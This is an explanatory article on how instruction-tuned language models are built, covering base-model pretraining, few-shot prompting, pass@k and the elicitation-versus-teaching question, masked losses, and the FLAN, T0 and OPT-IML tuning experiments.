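# Instruction-tuned language models: base model, instruction tuning and targeted elicitation

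## Base models and the three steps

An instruction-tuned language model is a computer program that responds to requests with text and usually does what the user asks. To make one, developers first train a *base model* to predict text, most of it from the web. They then apply *instruction tuning*, further training on many requests paired with good responses. A third step, *targeted elicitation*, uses prompts or more training to bring out one chosen ability, such as mathematics or medical question answering. *Post-training* means all training after the base model. ChatGPT and Claude run on models that went through some version of this process.

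Researchers disagree about what the later steps do. Some think the abilities come almost entirely from the base model and later training only makes them easier to reach (the strong form of this view is the superficial alignment hypothesis). Others think post-training can also teach a model new abilities. The answer matters in practice because, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring out an ability that a model already has, while adding an absent ability takes more of both.

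### Tokens and next-token prediction

A language model processes and produces text as *tokens*, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Modern models get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that starts with small units and repeatedly merges the pairs that occur together most often. The vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, *From Tokens to Agents*, 2026). The model receives each token as a number and has no direct access to the letters inside it, which is why models until recently miscounted the r's in "strawberry".

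From the tokens so far, the model computes a conditional probability for every token in the vocabulary: the chance that this token comes next, given everything before it. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Pretraining produces a base model by running real text through the model and adjusting its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to lower the loss. The loss on each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is 0.69 when that probability was 0.5, and 4.6 when it was 0.01. According to Lambert in *Lecture 1*, from a course on post-training, models often train on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, and labs gather 10 to 20 times as much text as they use. To generate text, the program draws one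 token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

This objective rewards likely text, which is not always correct. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a textbook that prints a wrong answer on purpose and then explains the mistake. A base model trained on such books may continue a multiple-choice question with a wrong option followed by the reason it is wrong, which is a good continuation by the standard of pretraining. Chan et al. found passages of this kind in one public pretraining dataset, including a deliberately wrong solution to a problem in Bayesian inference.

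### Why a base model may not answer

The best-known illustration comes from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the January 2022 announcement of InstructGPT, an instruction-tuned version of the base model GPT-3. The prompt was "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with requests to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a 6-year-old. InstructGPT answered that people went to the moon and took pictures. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was guessing at a pattern, as if the prompt were text on some random web page. On a web page, a line like this is often part of a list, so a similar line is a likely continuation.

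A base model may be able to answer a question even when it fails to do so. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 what a list in a short piece of code was for. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, but it did answer the question in about half of its attempts. They chose the prompts to illustrate the behaviour but did not select the outputs. Lambert's lecture has a newer example, in which the model had the relevant fact before tuning. Given "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B wrote "George W. Bush" and then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, a tuned version of the same model, named Bush, gave the dates of his presidency and stopped.

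### Few-shot prompting

The first way around the problem needed no extra training. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and put solved examples of a task into its prompt. For translation, a prompt could contain two English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then a third English sentence alone. The most likely continuation is a French translation of the third sentence. They typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could process at once. They called this *few-shot* prompting, with *one-shot* for a single example and *zero-shot* for an instruction alone.

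On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot, with the same weights throughout. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples at inference time or recognizes one from pretraining. Recognition is more plausible for trivia, since a few dozen solved questions do not contain the answer to the next one.

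A base model given a few-shot prompt often doesn't stop after its answer. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports that base models given five examples frequently go on to write more question-and-answer pairs. Human raters also still preferred the tuned model in tests by Ouyang and colleagues, choosing InstructGPT's output over plain GPT-3's 85% of the time and over few-shot GPT-3's 71% of the time. Since 50% would be parity, the examples closed about 40% of the gap.

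### What goes into each step and what comes out

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | An untrained network and trillions of tokens of text | A model that continues any text plausibly |
| Instruction tuning | The base model and thousands to millions of requests with good responses, often with human judgments of which response is better | A model that carries out requests, including kinds of request absent from the tuning data |
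| Targeted elicitation | A base or instruction-tuned model, and prompts, examples or checkable problems from one field | The same weights with a better prompt, or new weights, and better results in that field |

In practice, these steps overlap, beginning in pretraining. Many developers now end pretraining with mid-training, a phase in which the model trains on a smaller, cleaner body of text, often mathematics or code. Lambert notes that this is making base models more flexible. A base model of 2026 is therefore a different starting point from GPT-3, and a finding that it "already had" some mathematical skill may partly reflect the text its developers chose for late pretraining.

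InstructGPT's well-known "three steps" are different from the three in the table. First, people write demonstrations for the model to imitate. Second, people compare outputs, and the developers train a reward model to predict which output people will prefer. Third, reinforcement learning trains the model to score highly with that reward model. Ouyang and colleagues started from a pretrained GPT-3, so their three steps together make up a single step of the table, instruction tuning.

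### Eliciting an ability and teaching one

To *elicit* an ability is to make a model do reliably what it could already do, while to *teach* one is to make it do something it couldn't. In its 2022 announcement of InstructGPT, OpenAI wrote that one way to think of the tuning is that it "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining and so had limited room to teach. Ouyang and colleagues' figures support the compute claim. The two main training runs used 4.9 and 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations per second), against 3,640 for GPT-3. But low compute is only indirect evidence that the tuning elicited abilities rather than taught them, and these figures are from 2022. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with chapters updated into 2026, Lambert describes post-training compute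 as scaling rapidly since then, especially for reinforcement learning.

In *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model*, the forum user rpglover64 (2023) described following instructions as a new capability that tuning had built on top of token prediction. Another user, Jozdien, replied that base GPT-3 already follows instructions inside a simple question-and-answer template, and that tuning mostly removes the need for the template and makes the model stop in time. rpglover64 disputed the claim that this difference isn't qualitative. Without an agreed test for what counts as a qualitative difference, people can look at the same behaviour and still disagree, mostly about words.

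*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) proposes a practical test of whether training elicited a behaviour or taught it, based on what the base model produces within a finite number of attempts. If the base model produces the right behaviour when sampled many times, training that makes it common has elicited it. If it doesn't, and the trained model does, there is a case that training taught it. The number of attempts has to be limited because a language model gives almost every string of tokens some probability above zero. A benchmark score can't replace this test because, as Donoway and colleagues observe, a model with a hidden ability and a model with no ability can start from the same zero-shot score, and both can improve with training.

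### Pass@k

The usual measure for this is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. It comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's programming model Codex. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent try, it fails *k* times in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

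A base model that is right in 5% of samples has a pass@1 of 5%, but its pass@64 is $1-0.95^{64}$, or about 96%. If training then raises its pass@1 to 95%, it may only have moved probability from wrong answers to right ones, without teaching the model anything new, because the base model would almost always have found the answer within 64 tries. On a benchmark that allows one try per problem, the improvement would look like a new ability. It is also very large for a user who cannot check 64 answers.

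Li and Liu's mathematics indicates how little it takes to produce such a jump. Much reinforcement learning on language models maximizes a reward *R* minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the model's starting point. Taking the base model as that starting point, the ideal result is

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the base model's probability for response *y* to prompt *x*, and $Z$ rescales the total to 1. Let a correct answer earn a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and set $\beta$ to 0.17. Correct answers then gain a factor of about 360 over wrong ones, which turns odds of 1 to 19 into odds of 19 to 1. Success goes from 5% to 95%, and every response in the new distribution was already in the old one.

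In practice nobody knows *p*, so evaluators draw *n* samples, count the *c* correct ones and compute

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

This is the chance that *k* samples drawn without replacement from the *n* include a correct one. Putting the measured rate *c/n* into the simpler formula underestimates this chance on average. With 5 correct out of 100 and *k* = 10, the simpler formula gives 40.1% and the unbiased one 41.6%. Both formulas require independent samples for the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) finds that evaluators violate this condition when they count one program's test cases as separate attempts.

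A benchmark's pass@k is an average over problems, each with its own *p*, as *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) explains, so the 5% example depends on how the successes are spread across problems. A model that solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time has a pass@64 of 96%. A model that always solves five of them and never solves the other 95 has the same single-try score, but its pass@64 stays at 5%. If training raised the single-try score to 95%, that would suggest teaching in the second case but not in the first. It is therefore more useful to compare results before and after training over many values of *k*, problem by problem where possible.

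There are several ways to misread such a comparison. Guessing inflates pass@*k*. Picking at random among four options gives a pass@64 above 99.99%, so the measure is informative only when lucky guesses are rare. Whether a model counts as having an ability also depends on *k*. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries has a pass@64 of 0.6% and a pass@10,000 of 63%. A base model may also fail only because it didn't treat the prompt as a question. Chan and colleagues argue that a base model's outputs can't be taken as genuine attempts at an answer, so a comparison that gives it a question without examples will tend to understate what it can do.

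The distinction between eliciting an ability and teaching one is hardest to apply to long tasks. A base model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time completes all 20 about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it completes the task 36% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but was very unlikely to produce a full solution in the number of attempts people normally sample. Li and Liu put such cases in a separate class, "barrier-crossing discovery". They argue that reward alone is rarely enough to get a model to these solutions, and that training also has to change how the model generates its attempts, for instance through search, tools or rewards for useful intermediate steps.

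### Counting the information that training supplies

Another kind of evidence comes from measuring how much information training had to supply. For each training example, Donoway and colleagues record the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer under the model's predictions ($-\log_2 p$) just before it updates on that example. From each number they subtract the average number of bits still needed for new examples after training. They sum the differences to get the *excess description length*, which is roughly the amount of generalizable information the model learned from the data.

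Suppose a model answers four-option questions at chance, a loss of 2 bits per question, only because it doesn't use the expected format. One example may fix that, so the total loss above its final level is about 2 bits. A model that lacks the subject knowledge also starts at 2 bits per question, but it might need 10,000 examples at an average of 1 bit above its final level, for a total of 10,000 bits.

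*Bits That Count* applies the measure to real models, on tasks that include arithmetic, science questions and multi-step reasoning, and finds that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. Sometimes a single example is enough to elicit it. Controlled experiments in the same paper link the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limits how many weights training may change. Adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully tuned one, and adjusting thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. A hundred parameters can't store much knowledge of a subject, so in those cases the knowledge must have come largely from pretraining. The remaining few percent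 of the gap could have come from either elicitation or teaching. Donoway and colleagues also warn that learning the answer format produces an early burst of improvement distinct from acquiring the capability, so a quick gain at the start of training doesn't show what the rest of the training did.

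## Supervised instruction tuning and the first FLAN model

The simplest form of instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the base model on example answers with the same next-token loss as pretraining. By 2021, language researchers had many such answers in the labelled datasets they had spent years building for single-purpose programs, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, sentences with translations, and passages with questions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote 62 of these datasets as instructions, tuned a Google base model on them, and called the result FLAN.

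### Templates and mixing

In a dataset for natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), each row holds a premise, a hypothesis and a label. A *template* is fixed wording with gaps for these fields, used to turn each row into a request with a correct answer. For a template ending in "Does the premise entail the hypothesis?", a program fills in the two sentences and converts the label into "yes", "no" or "it's impossible to say".

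Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each dataset. Up to three reversed the task, for instance by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one. During training, each example used a randomly chosen template. For classification tasks, the researchers also listed the permitted answers at the end of the request, since a model may otherwise spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes".

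The datasets differed enormously in size, so Wei and colleagues limited how much the largest ones could dominate the training mix. They took at most 30,000 examples from each dataset and gave it no extra weight for examples beyond 3,000. Training then ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, which took about 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips. The total was about 246 million tokens, about a ten-thousandth of what the base model had processed in pretraining.

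Collections of such data phrase the same task very differently. *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022) compares four versions of one item from COPA, a test of cause and effect. The premise is "The terrorist set off the bomb", and the model has to choose between the bomb exploding and someone deactivating it.

| Collection | What the model receives | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Super-NaturalInstructions | A definition of the task and of the answer format, then the premise and two numbered alternatives | 1 |
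| PromptSource | A one-line exercise, then the premise, the word "so" and the alternatives | The bomb exploded. |
| FLAN | The premise, the question "What is the effect?" and a list of options | The bomb exploded. |
| CrossFit | The premise and alternatives labelled (A) and (B), with no instruction | The bomb exploded. |

A model trained on the CrossFit version has to infer the task from the layout. The target also matters because the whole answer in the first version is one digit, whereas in the others it begins with "The bomb", which both alternatives share. Only the next word depends on getting cause and effect right.

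### The masked loss

Let $s$ be the instruction together with its input, and $t_1,\dots,t_n$ the tokens of the target answer. Iyer and colleagues give the loss for one example as

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p(t_j\mid s,t_1,\dots,t_{j-1})$$

Suppose the request is to translate "The dog runs" into French and the target is "Le chien court", counted here as three tokens. Wei and colleagues report that their base model, given a request like this, continued with "The dog runs after the cat". It evidently put little probability on a French word at that point. With invented numbers, the loss before and after tuning might be:

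| Target token | *p* before | Loss before | *p* after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| chien | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| court | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Whole answer | 0.007 | 4.96 | 0.432 | 0.84 |

When the program computes the loss on "chien", it gives the model the correct "Le" first, whatever the model would have written itself. In this example, about 92% of the improvement comes from the first token, where the model has to start translating instead of continuing in English. The model could already predict most of the French that follows. If elicitation is the right account of instruction tuning, the loss on real examples should often fall sharply on the tokens that determine the kind of response and only slightly elsewhere.

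The loss has no terms for the instruction tokens, a practice known as *masking*. The model still processes the instruction, and every probability in the sum depends on it. The loss on the full text would split into two parts:

$$-\log p(s,t)=-\log p(s)-\log p(t\mid s)$$

Masking drops the first part of the loss, which measures how well the model predicts the request. In use, a person writes the request, so the model doesn't need to predict it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that computing the loss on prompts wastes training signal and can lead a model to memorize them. The waste can be large. If the model gives "translate" a probability of 0.001 after "Please", that one word adds 6.9 to the loss, more than the entire French answer did before tuning.

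The same rule applies to conversations and agents. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), the first paper on the Tülu models, applies the loss only to the assistant's turns. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that developers training agents also have to mask the output of tools, or they will train the model to predict what a search engine returns. Conversation data puts special markers around each turn, and Chan and colleagues point out that the text after the assistant's marker is always a successful response. Because this isn't always true of responses in pretraining text, the marker can teach the model to expect a correct answer next.

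Leaving the instruction out of the training loss entirely may not be the best choice, however. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, found that including it helped most when instructions were long and answers short, or when there were few training examples. They attribute this to less overfitting, since their models had a higher loss on the training data but a lower one on new data. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, trained on datasets with short answers and got better results on multiple-choice and short-answer benchmarks when they gave prompt tokens a small weight in the loss, between 0.01 and 0.5.

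Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, trained 525 models, trying 35 combinations of prompt and response loss weights on each of 15 pairings of base model and dataset. The standard loss never had the best average score in any pairing, and the best combination beat it by 6.55% on average. But they chose the best combination using the same benchmark scores they report, so some of its advantage may be luck. If all 35 combinations were equally good, the standard loss would still miss first place in all 15 pairings about 65% of the time by chance. The size of the gains is better evidence, although it varies a lot, with six gains above 10% and the other nine below 5%. In many cases, training on prompts alone also improved instruction following over the base model. Those models never trained on responses, so they can't have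 learned the skill from demonstrations of good answers.

### FLAN and the held-out cluster

FLAN's base model, LaMDA-PT, had 137 billion parameters and was pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, code, dialogue and Wikipedia. To test whether tuning helped with new kinds of task, Wei and colleagues sorted their datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. To test inference, for example, they removed every inference dataset from the tuning mixture, tuned the model on the rest and gave it inference questions. They tuned a separate model for each cluster they tested, so "FLAN" in the results below refers to a set of models with different tuning mixtures.

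Some earlier work had removed only the test dataset from training, so a model could be trained on one inference dataset while another still counted as unseen. Wei and colleagues also removed neighbouring clusters that they considered closely related. When they tested inference, for example, they left paraphrase detection out of training, because two sentences that mean the same thing follow from each other.

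Zero-shot FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. For these counts, Wei and colleagues used the template that did best on a separate set of labelled examples, so the setting was not purely zero-shot. Averaged over all templates, FLAN still scored well above zero-shot GPT-3 on some datasets, including RTE (inference), at 78.3% against 63.5%, and OpenbookQA (science questions), at 77.4% against 57.6%. GPT-3 was the larger model, at 175 billion parameters, but FLAN's base model, LaMDA-PT, was pretrained on almost five times as much data. Some of FLAN's lead may therefore come from the base model rather than the tuning.

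FLAN's own base model is a cleaner comparison. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for translation, where it gives BLEU, a 0-to-100 score for overlap with a reference translation. The few-shot prompts had five examples, or ten for TriviaQA.

| Dataset | Base model, zero-shot | Base model, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
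| English to French (BLEU) | 11.2 | 31.5 | 32.9 |
| ANLI, round 1 (inference) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |

In the first three rows, a few examples raised the base model to almost exactly FLAN's level. We would expect this if tuning and examples both elicited the same existing ability. On ANLI, where chance is 33.3%, five examples didn't help, but FLAN still gained about 8 points without having been tuned on any inference data. Either FLAN learned something from the other tasks that carries over to inference, or tuning brought out an ability that five examples couldn't. The base model's zero-shot scores may also be somewhat low, because Wei and colleagues tested it with prompts that others had written for GPT-3.

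Instruction tuning helped little on tasks that already resemble continuing ordinary text. On COPA the base model scored 90.0% and FLAN 90.6%, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, FLAN was slightly worse (56.4% against 57.0%). FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven commonsense and coreference tasks (coreference means working out which person or thing a word refers to). Wei and colleagues conclude that instructions are largely redundant when a task has the same form as pretraining. FLAN also failed at some very simple requests. It couldn't return the second word of a sentence, and when asked to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question.

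### Clusters, model size and instructions

Wei and colleagues then varied one factor at a time. They held out inference, closed-book question answering and commonsense reasoning, and tuned the model on one cluster, then two, up to seven. Average performance on the held-out clusters rose with every added cluster except sentiment analysis, and had not levelled off at seven (later projects used well over a thousand tasks). Using four datasets per cluster instead of one improved results by almost 10%. Adding templates for each dataset made hardly any difference, which surprised them because they had written ten per dataset to keep the model from overfitting to one wording.

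Instruction tuning improved results on held-out tasks for models of 68 and 137 billion parameters but worsened results for models of 8 billion and below. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning around 40 tasks used up a small model's capacity, whereas a large model had enough left over to learn to follow instructions in general.

They also tested whether the instructions mattered, since training on many tasks at once might have been enough. They trained one model on only inputs and outputs, so that "The dog runs.", for example, was followed directly by its translation. For another, they put the names of the task and dataset before each input. The scores are averages over four held-out clusters.

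| Training prompt | Test prompt | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions (FLAN) | Instructions | 55.2 |
| Task and dataset name | Task and dataset name | 47.0 |
| Task and dataset name | Instructions | 46.6 |
| Input only | Instructions | 37.3 |

The bottom row exaggerates the effect because that model was first given instructions in the test. The second row is a fairer comparison because it uses the same format in training and testing, and its gap is about 8 points. The gap varies by cluster. The model with dataset names scored higher than FLAN on inference (60.2 against 56.2), largely because of one dataset with only 56 test examples, while FLAN led on closed-book questions (56.6 against 40.8).

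### T0

Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) did much the same thing at almost the same time in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. Their 11-billion-parameter model, T0, was built from T5, an encoder-decoder model. One half of such a network processes the input and the other half generates the output. The model is trained to generate only the output, so the masking is built in. They held out four kinds of task at once (inference, coreference, sentence completion and choosing the right sense of a word) and tested a single model on all of them. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets with about a sixteenth of the parameters. They reported the median score across all their prompts rather than the best.

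T0's results contradict FLAN's ablations in two ways. A version with only 3 billion parameters also improved on held-out tasks, and training on more prompts per dataset helped. Sanh and colleagues proposed two explanations but didn't test them. The first is that T0 is based on T5, which was originally pretrained to fill in missing words, and this often prepares a model for later training better than next-token prediction does. The second is that T0's prompts were more varied, because they came from 36 contributors who were encouraged to be creative. One prompt, for example, is written as a Quora administrator asking whether to merge two questions.

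Later work suggests that the encoder-decoder design isn't the whole explanation. In *The Right Time Matters*, He, Ding and colleagues (2024) tuned LLaMA-2-7B, which is the same general type of model as FLAN and slightly smaller than the 8-billion-parameter version that got worse. Its scores on unseen tasks rose from about 15 to over 35 after 160 training examples. So instruction tuning doesn't always harm models this small, and why it harmed FLAN's small models remains unclear. Such a large gain from so few examples also fits elicitation better than teaching, though part of it may come from the model learning the answer format.

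### What a held-out cluster can show

When FLAN improves on natural language inference with no inference data in its tuning mixture, the gain must carry over from tuning on other tasks, such as translation and summarization. The model may have learned to treat the prompt as a request, for example, or to choose from the listed options. This is evidence of generalization across kinds of task, which a score on new examples from a familiar dataset can't provide.

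However, the design controls only the tuning data, so the model may have encountered a held-out task during pretraining. Sanh and colleagues point out that many websites consist of trivia questions with their answers, so pretraining may include explicit practice at question answering.

To check for leaked test questions, Wei and colleagues looked for test examples that shared a run of roughly 13 words with the pretraining text. They found no sign that FLAN did systematically better on datasets with more overlap. But a search for shared wording misses paraphrases. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for *semantic duplicates*, which are items worded differently from a test problem but whose solution is enough to solve it. Every problem in the programming benchmark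 MBPP had at least one. The 13-word filter from the GPT-3 paper removed only 0.1% of the MBPP duplicates they found.

The clusters themselves are also a matter of judgement. Wei and colleagues acknowledge some subjectivity in assigning tasks to them, and Sanh and colleagues call the categories fuzzy. The inference dataset QNLI shows how material can cross a boundary. Its creators made it from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, by asking whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Removing the inference cluster leaves SQuAD in the tuning mixture, so a model can practise finding answers in the same kind of passage and then meet a closely related task as "unseen". (QNLI was not among the 25 datasets in the GPT-3 comparison.)

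Merging collections makes overlap between training and test tasks harder to control. Iyer and colleagues combined eight collections and found SQuAD in almost all of them. They compared training and test tasks for shared sequences of 13 tokens and manually checked about 14,000 task pairs in which more than 1% of the test examples overlapped. If training on one task would have given an unfair advantage on the other, they removed one of the two.

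He and colleagues question whether "unseen task" is the right unit, since the model processes individual examples without access to the categories people put them in. When they grouped the training data by task, the loss on some unseen tasks stayed level for hundreds of steps and then fell suddenly. They also ordered the examples by similarity to the test set, and generalization improved when the most similar ones came early. They conclude that the generalization isn't truly zero-shot, because it depends on how closely individual training examples resemble the test set.

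Holding out a whole cluster is still useful, and Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments suggest why it is better than holding out part of a benchmark. They tuned Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Accuracy on a related benchmark stayed flat, but that benchmark is a weak control because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it. If they had tested only on the unseen half, the gain would have looked like better reasoning. Holding out a whole cluster removes this source of error for the tuning data, as long as no other cluster contains a task closely related to the test. The held-out clusters still cover only the kinds of task that researchers had already made into datasets, and Ouyang and colleagues later found that models tuned on the FLAN and T0 data did poorly on requests from real users.

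## How OPT-IML and Flan-PaLM scaled instruction tuning

FLAN's scores on held-out clusters were still rising when Wei and colleagues added their last cluster, which suggested that tuning on many more tasks would help. In late 2022, Meta tuned OPT-IML on up to 1,991 tasks, and Google tuned Flan-PaLM and Flan-T5 on 1,836. Most of the tasks were the same, but a Flan-T5 model with 3 billion parameters outscored the largest OPT-IML model, which has 175 billion, on two difficult benchmarks. The number of tasks can't explain that result, so the cause must be the base models, how the two teams prepared and mixed their data, or both.

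### OPT-IML's tasks and training

OPT is a family of open base models from Meta that perform about as well as GPT-3. IML stands for "instruction meta-learning", another name for instruction tuning. Iyer and colleagues merged eight collections of tasks, including the FLAN data, PromptSource (the source of T0's prompts) and Super-NaturalInstructions, which alone has 1,613 tasks. They trained on about 1,500 tasks and used others to test three levels of generalization, of which the FLAN experiments had covered only the first.

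| Level | What the model trains on | Examples of test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| New category | Nothing from the category | Cause and effect, grammar correction, word analogies |
| New task in a known category | Other tasks from the category | RACE (reading comprehension), GSM8K (school mathematics) |
| New examples of a known task | Other examples of the same task | SQuAD (reading comprehension) |

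*Towards Large Language Models for Everyone* (Lin, 2024), a thesis by one of OPT-IML's lead researchers, reports that OPT-IML did best on tasks it had seen in training, where it came close to models built for a single task. It did next best on new tasks from categories it had seen. On new categories, it beat its base model but often fell well short of specialized models.

Tuning used about 2 billion tokens, or 0.6% of OPT's pretraining budget. It took 19 hours on 64 GPUs for the 30-billion-parameter model and 72 hours on 128 GPUs for the 175-billion-parameter model. To avoid wasting computation on short examples, Iyer and colleagues packed several into each 2,048-token sequence and prevented the model from attending to one example while it processed another.

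OPT-IML scored the tests in two ways. When a task listed its possible answers, the one the model gave the highest probability counted as its answer. Otherwise the model wrote an answer, which was usually scored with Rouge-L, a measure of how much of the wording matches a reference answer in the same order. A correct answer worded differently from the reference can therefore score close to zero.

### Experiments with the tuning mixture

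Iyer and colleagues changed one factor at a time on the 30-billion-parameter model. They started with the cap on large datasets, which FLAN had set at 3,000 examples, and tried values from 128 to 16,384 as well as no effective cap. Every capped model beat the uncapped one on average. The exact value hardly mattered up to 4,096, which they chose, and even a cap of 128 did almost as well. A cap of 512 already affected 97% of the datasets, so a cap of 128 gives nearly all of them equal weight. The model therefore apparently gained little from training on more examples from the large datasets.

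The proportions of the collections mattered more. Sampling by size would have drawn 71% of the examples from Super-NaturalInstructions, 18% from PromptSource and 5% from FLAN, and biased the model towards the first collection's rigid format. The final mixture drew 25%, 45% and 20% from them. Compared with sampling by size, it raised the zero-shot score on new FLAN categories from 79.2 to 88.8 but lowered the five-shot score on reasoning tasks from 23.4 to 13.1. Leaving out the four smallest collections gave the worst model, although they made up about a tenth of the final mixture.

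The next experiment varied the number of training tasks. The scores below are zero-shot, then five-shot, and the last column averages all the test categories.

| Training tasks | Cause and effect (new category) | RACE (known category) | SQuAD (known task) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17.1 / 50.3 | 15.3 / 24.4 | 86.8 / 84.3 | 28.7 / 46.8 |
| 64 | 21.2 / 54.3 | 20.3 / 33.3 | 87.7 / 85.9 | 33.4 / 50.0 |
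| 256 | 51.2 / 57.1 | 36.6 / 32.7 | 87.2 / 85.2 | 37.7 / 50.7 |
| 1,024 | 55.3 / 59.7 | 64.0 / 59.8 | 87.2 / 84.9 | 44.5 / 56.9 |
| 1,531 | 62.1 / 59.6 | 65.1 / 58.0 | 86.4 / 81.5 | 44.7 / 56.0 |

More tasks helped a lot on unfamiliar tasks and not at all on SQuAD, which was in every training set. Most of the zero-shot gain looks like elicitation, because five examples in the prompt raised the 16-task model's score from 17.1 to 50.3, within 10 points of the model trained on all the tasks. On RACE, however, five examples helped the 16-task model only a little, while the extra tasks helped enormously. Tuning may have taught the model some reading comprehension, since the added tasks included others from RACE's category. It is also possible that five long passages didn't all fit into the prompt.

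The gains seem to level off after 1,024 tasks, but the evidence is weak because the last step, to 1,531 tasks, is just over half a doubling. From 16 to 1,024 tasks, the zero-shot average rose by about 2.6 points per doubling. At that rate, the last step would add 1.5 points. It added only 0.2, and the five-shot average fell by 0.9.

Iyer and colleagues also mixed pretraining text into the tuning data, which made training more stable. With 5% pretraining text, the five-shot average rose from 57.6 to 59.4, while the zero-shot average fell from 46.0 to 45.5. At 50%, both averages were below those of the model tuned without it. One explanation is that few-shot prompts require a model to continue a pattern, and pretraining text helps preserve this ability, while tuning on isolated requests doesn't exercise it.

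### Reasoning data

The final mixture also included 1% reasoning data, from datasets whose target answers contain a *chain of thought*, reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. For a question about how most people feel about a person they love, the target is "we care about people we love. The answer is care about". Iyer and colleagues collected 14 such datasets and held out two, GSM8K and StrategyQA, whose questions need several steps of inference. The score on these two rose from 12.2 to 31.6 when reasoning data made up 1% of the mixture, and was no higher with 2% or 4%.

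These averages are weaker evidence of better reasoning than they may seem. They combine a zero-shot score, which rose from 2.4 to 31.3, with a five-shot score, which rose from 22.0 to 32.0. Both are Rouge-L scores, so a model that gives only the final answer will score very low even if it is right. In another of Iyer and colleagues' experiments, a model that kept giving short answers scored 3.3 with five examples. So most of the zero-shot gain probably came from the model starting to write out its reasoning, whether or not the reasoning was correct.

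The test in *How Far Can Camels Go?* is better because it counts correct final answers. Tuning the base model LLaMA 13B on chain-of-thought data raised its GSM8K score from 14.5% to 40.0%. The prompt contained eight worked solutions both before and after tuning, so the base model had already been shown the format. But the tuning data contained similar problems, and the experiment doesn't show whether they taught the model some mathematics or made it more reliable at mathematics it could already do.

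### Dialogue and solved examples

Iyer and colleagues tried two other additions and left both out of the final models. The first, dialogue data, made up only 0.5% of the mixture but lowered the zero-shot average from 46.0 to 44.8, mainly because the model became worse at answering in a required format. Its score for detecting stereotypes, for instance, fell from 58.9 to 51.9, but Iyer and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the model became more biased.

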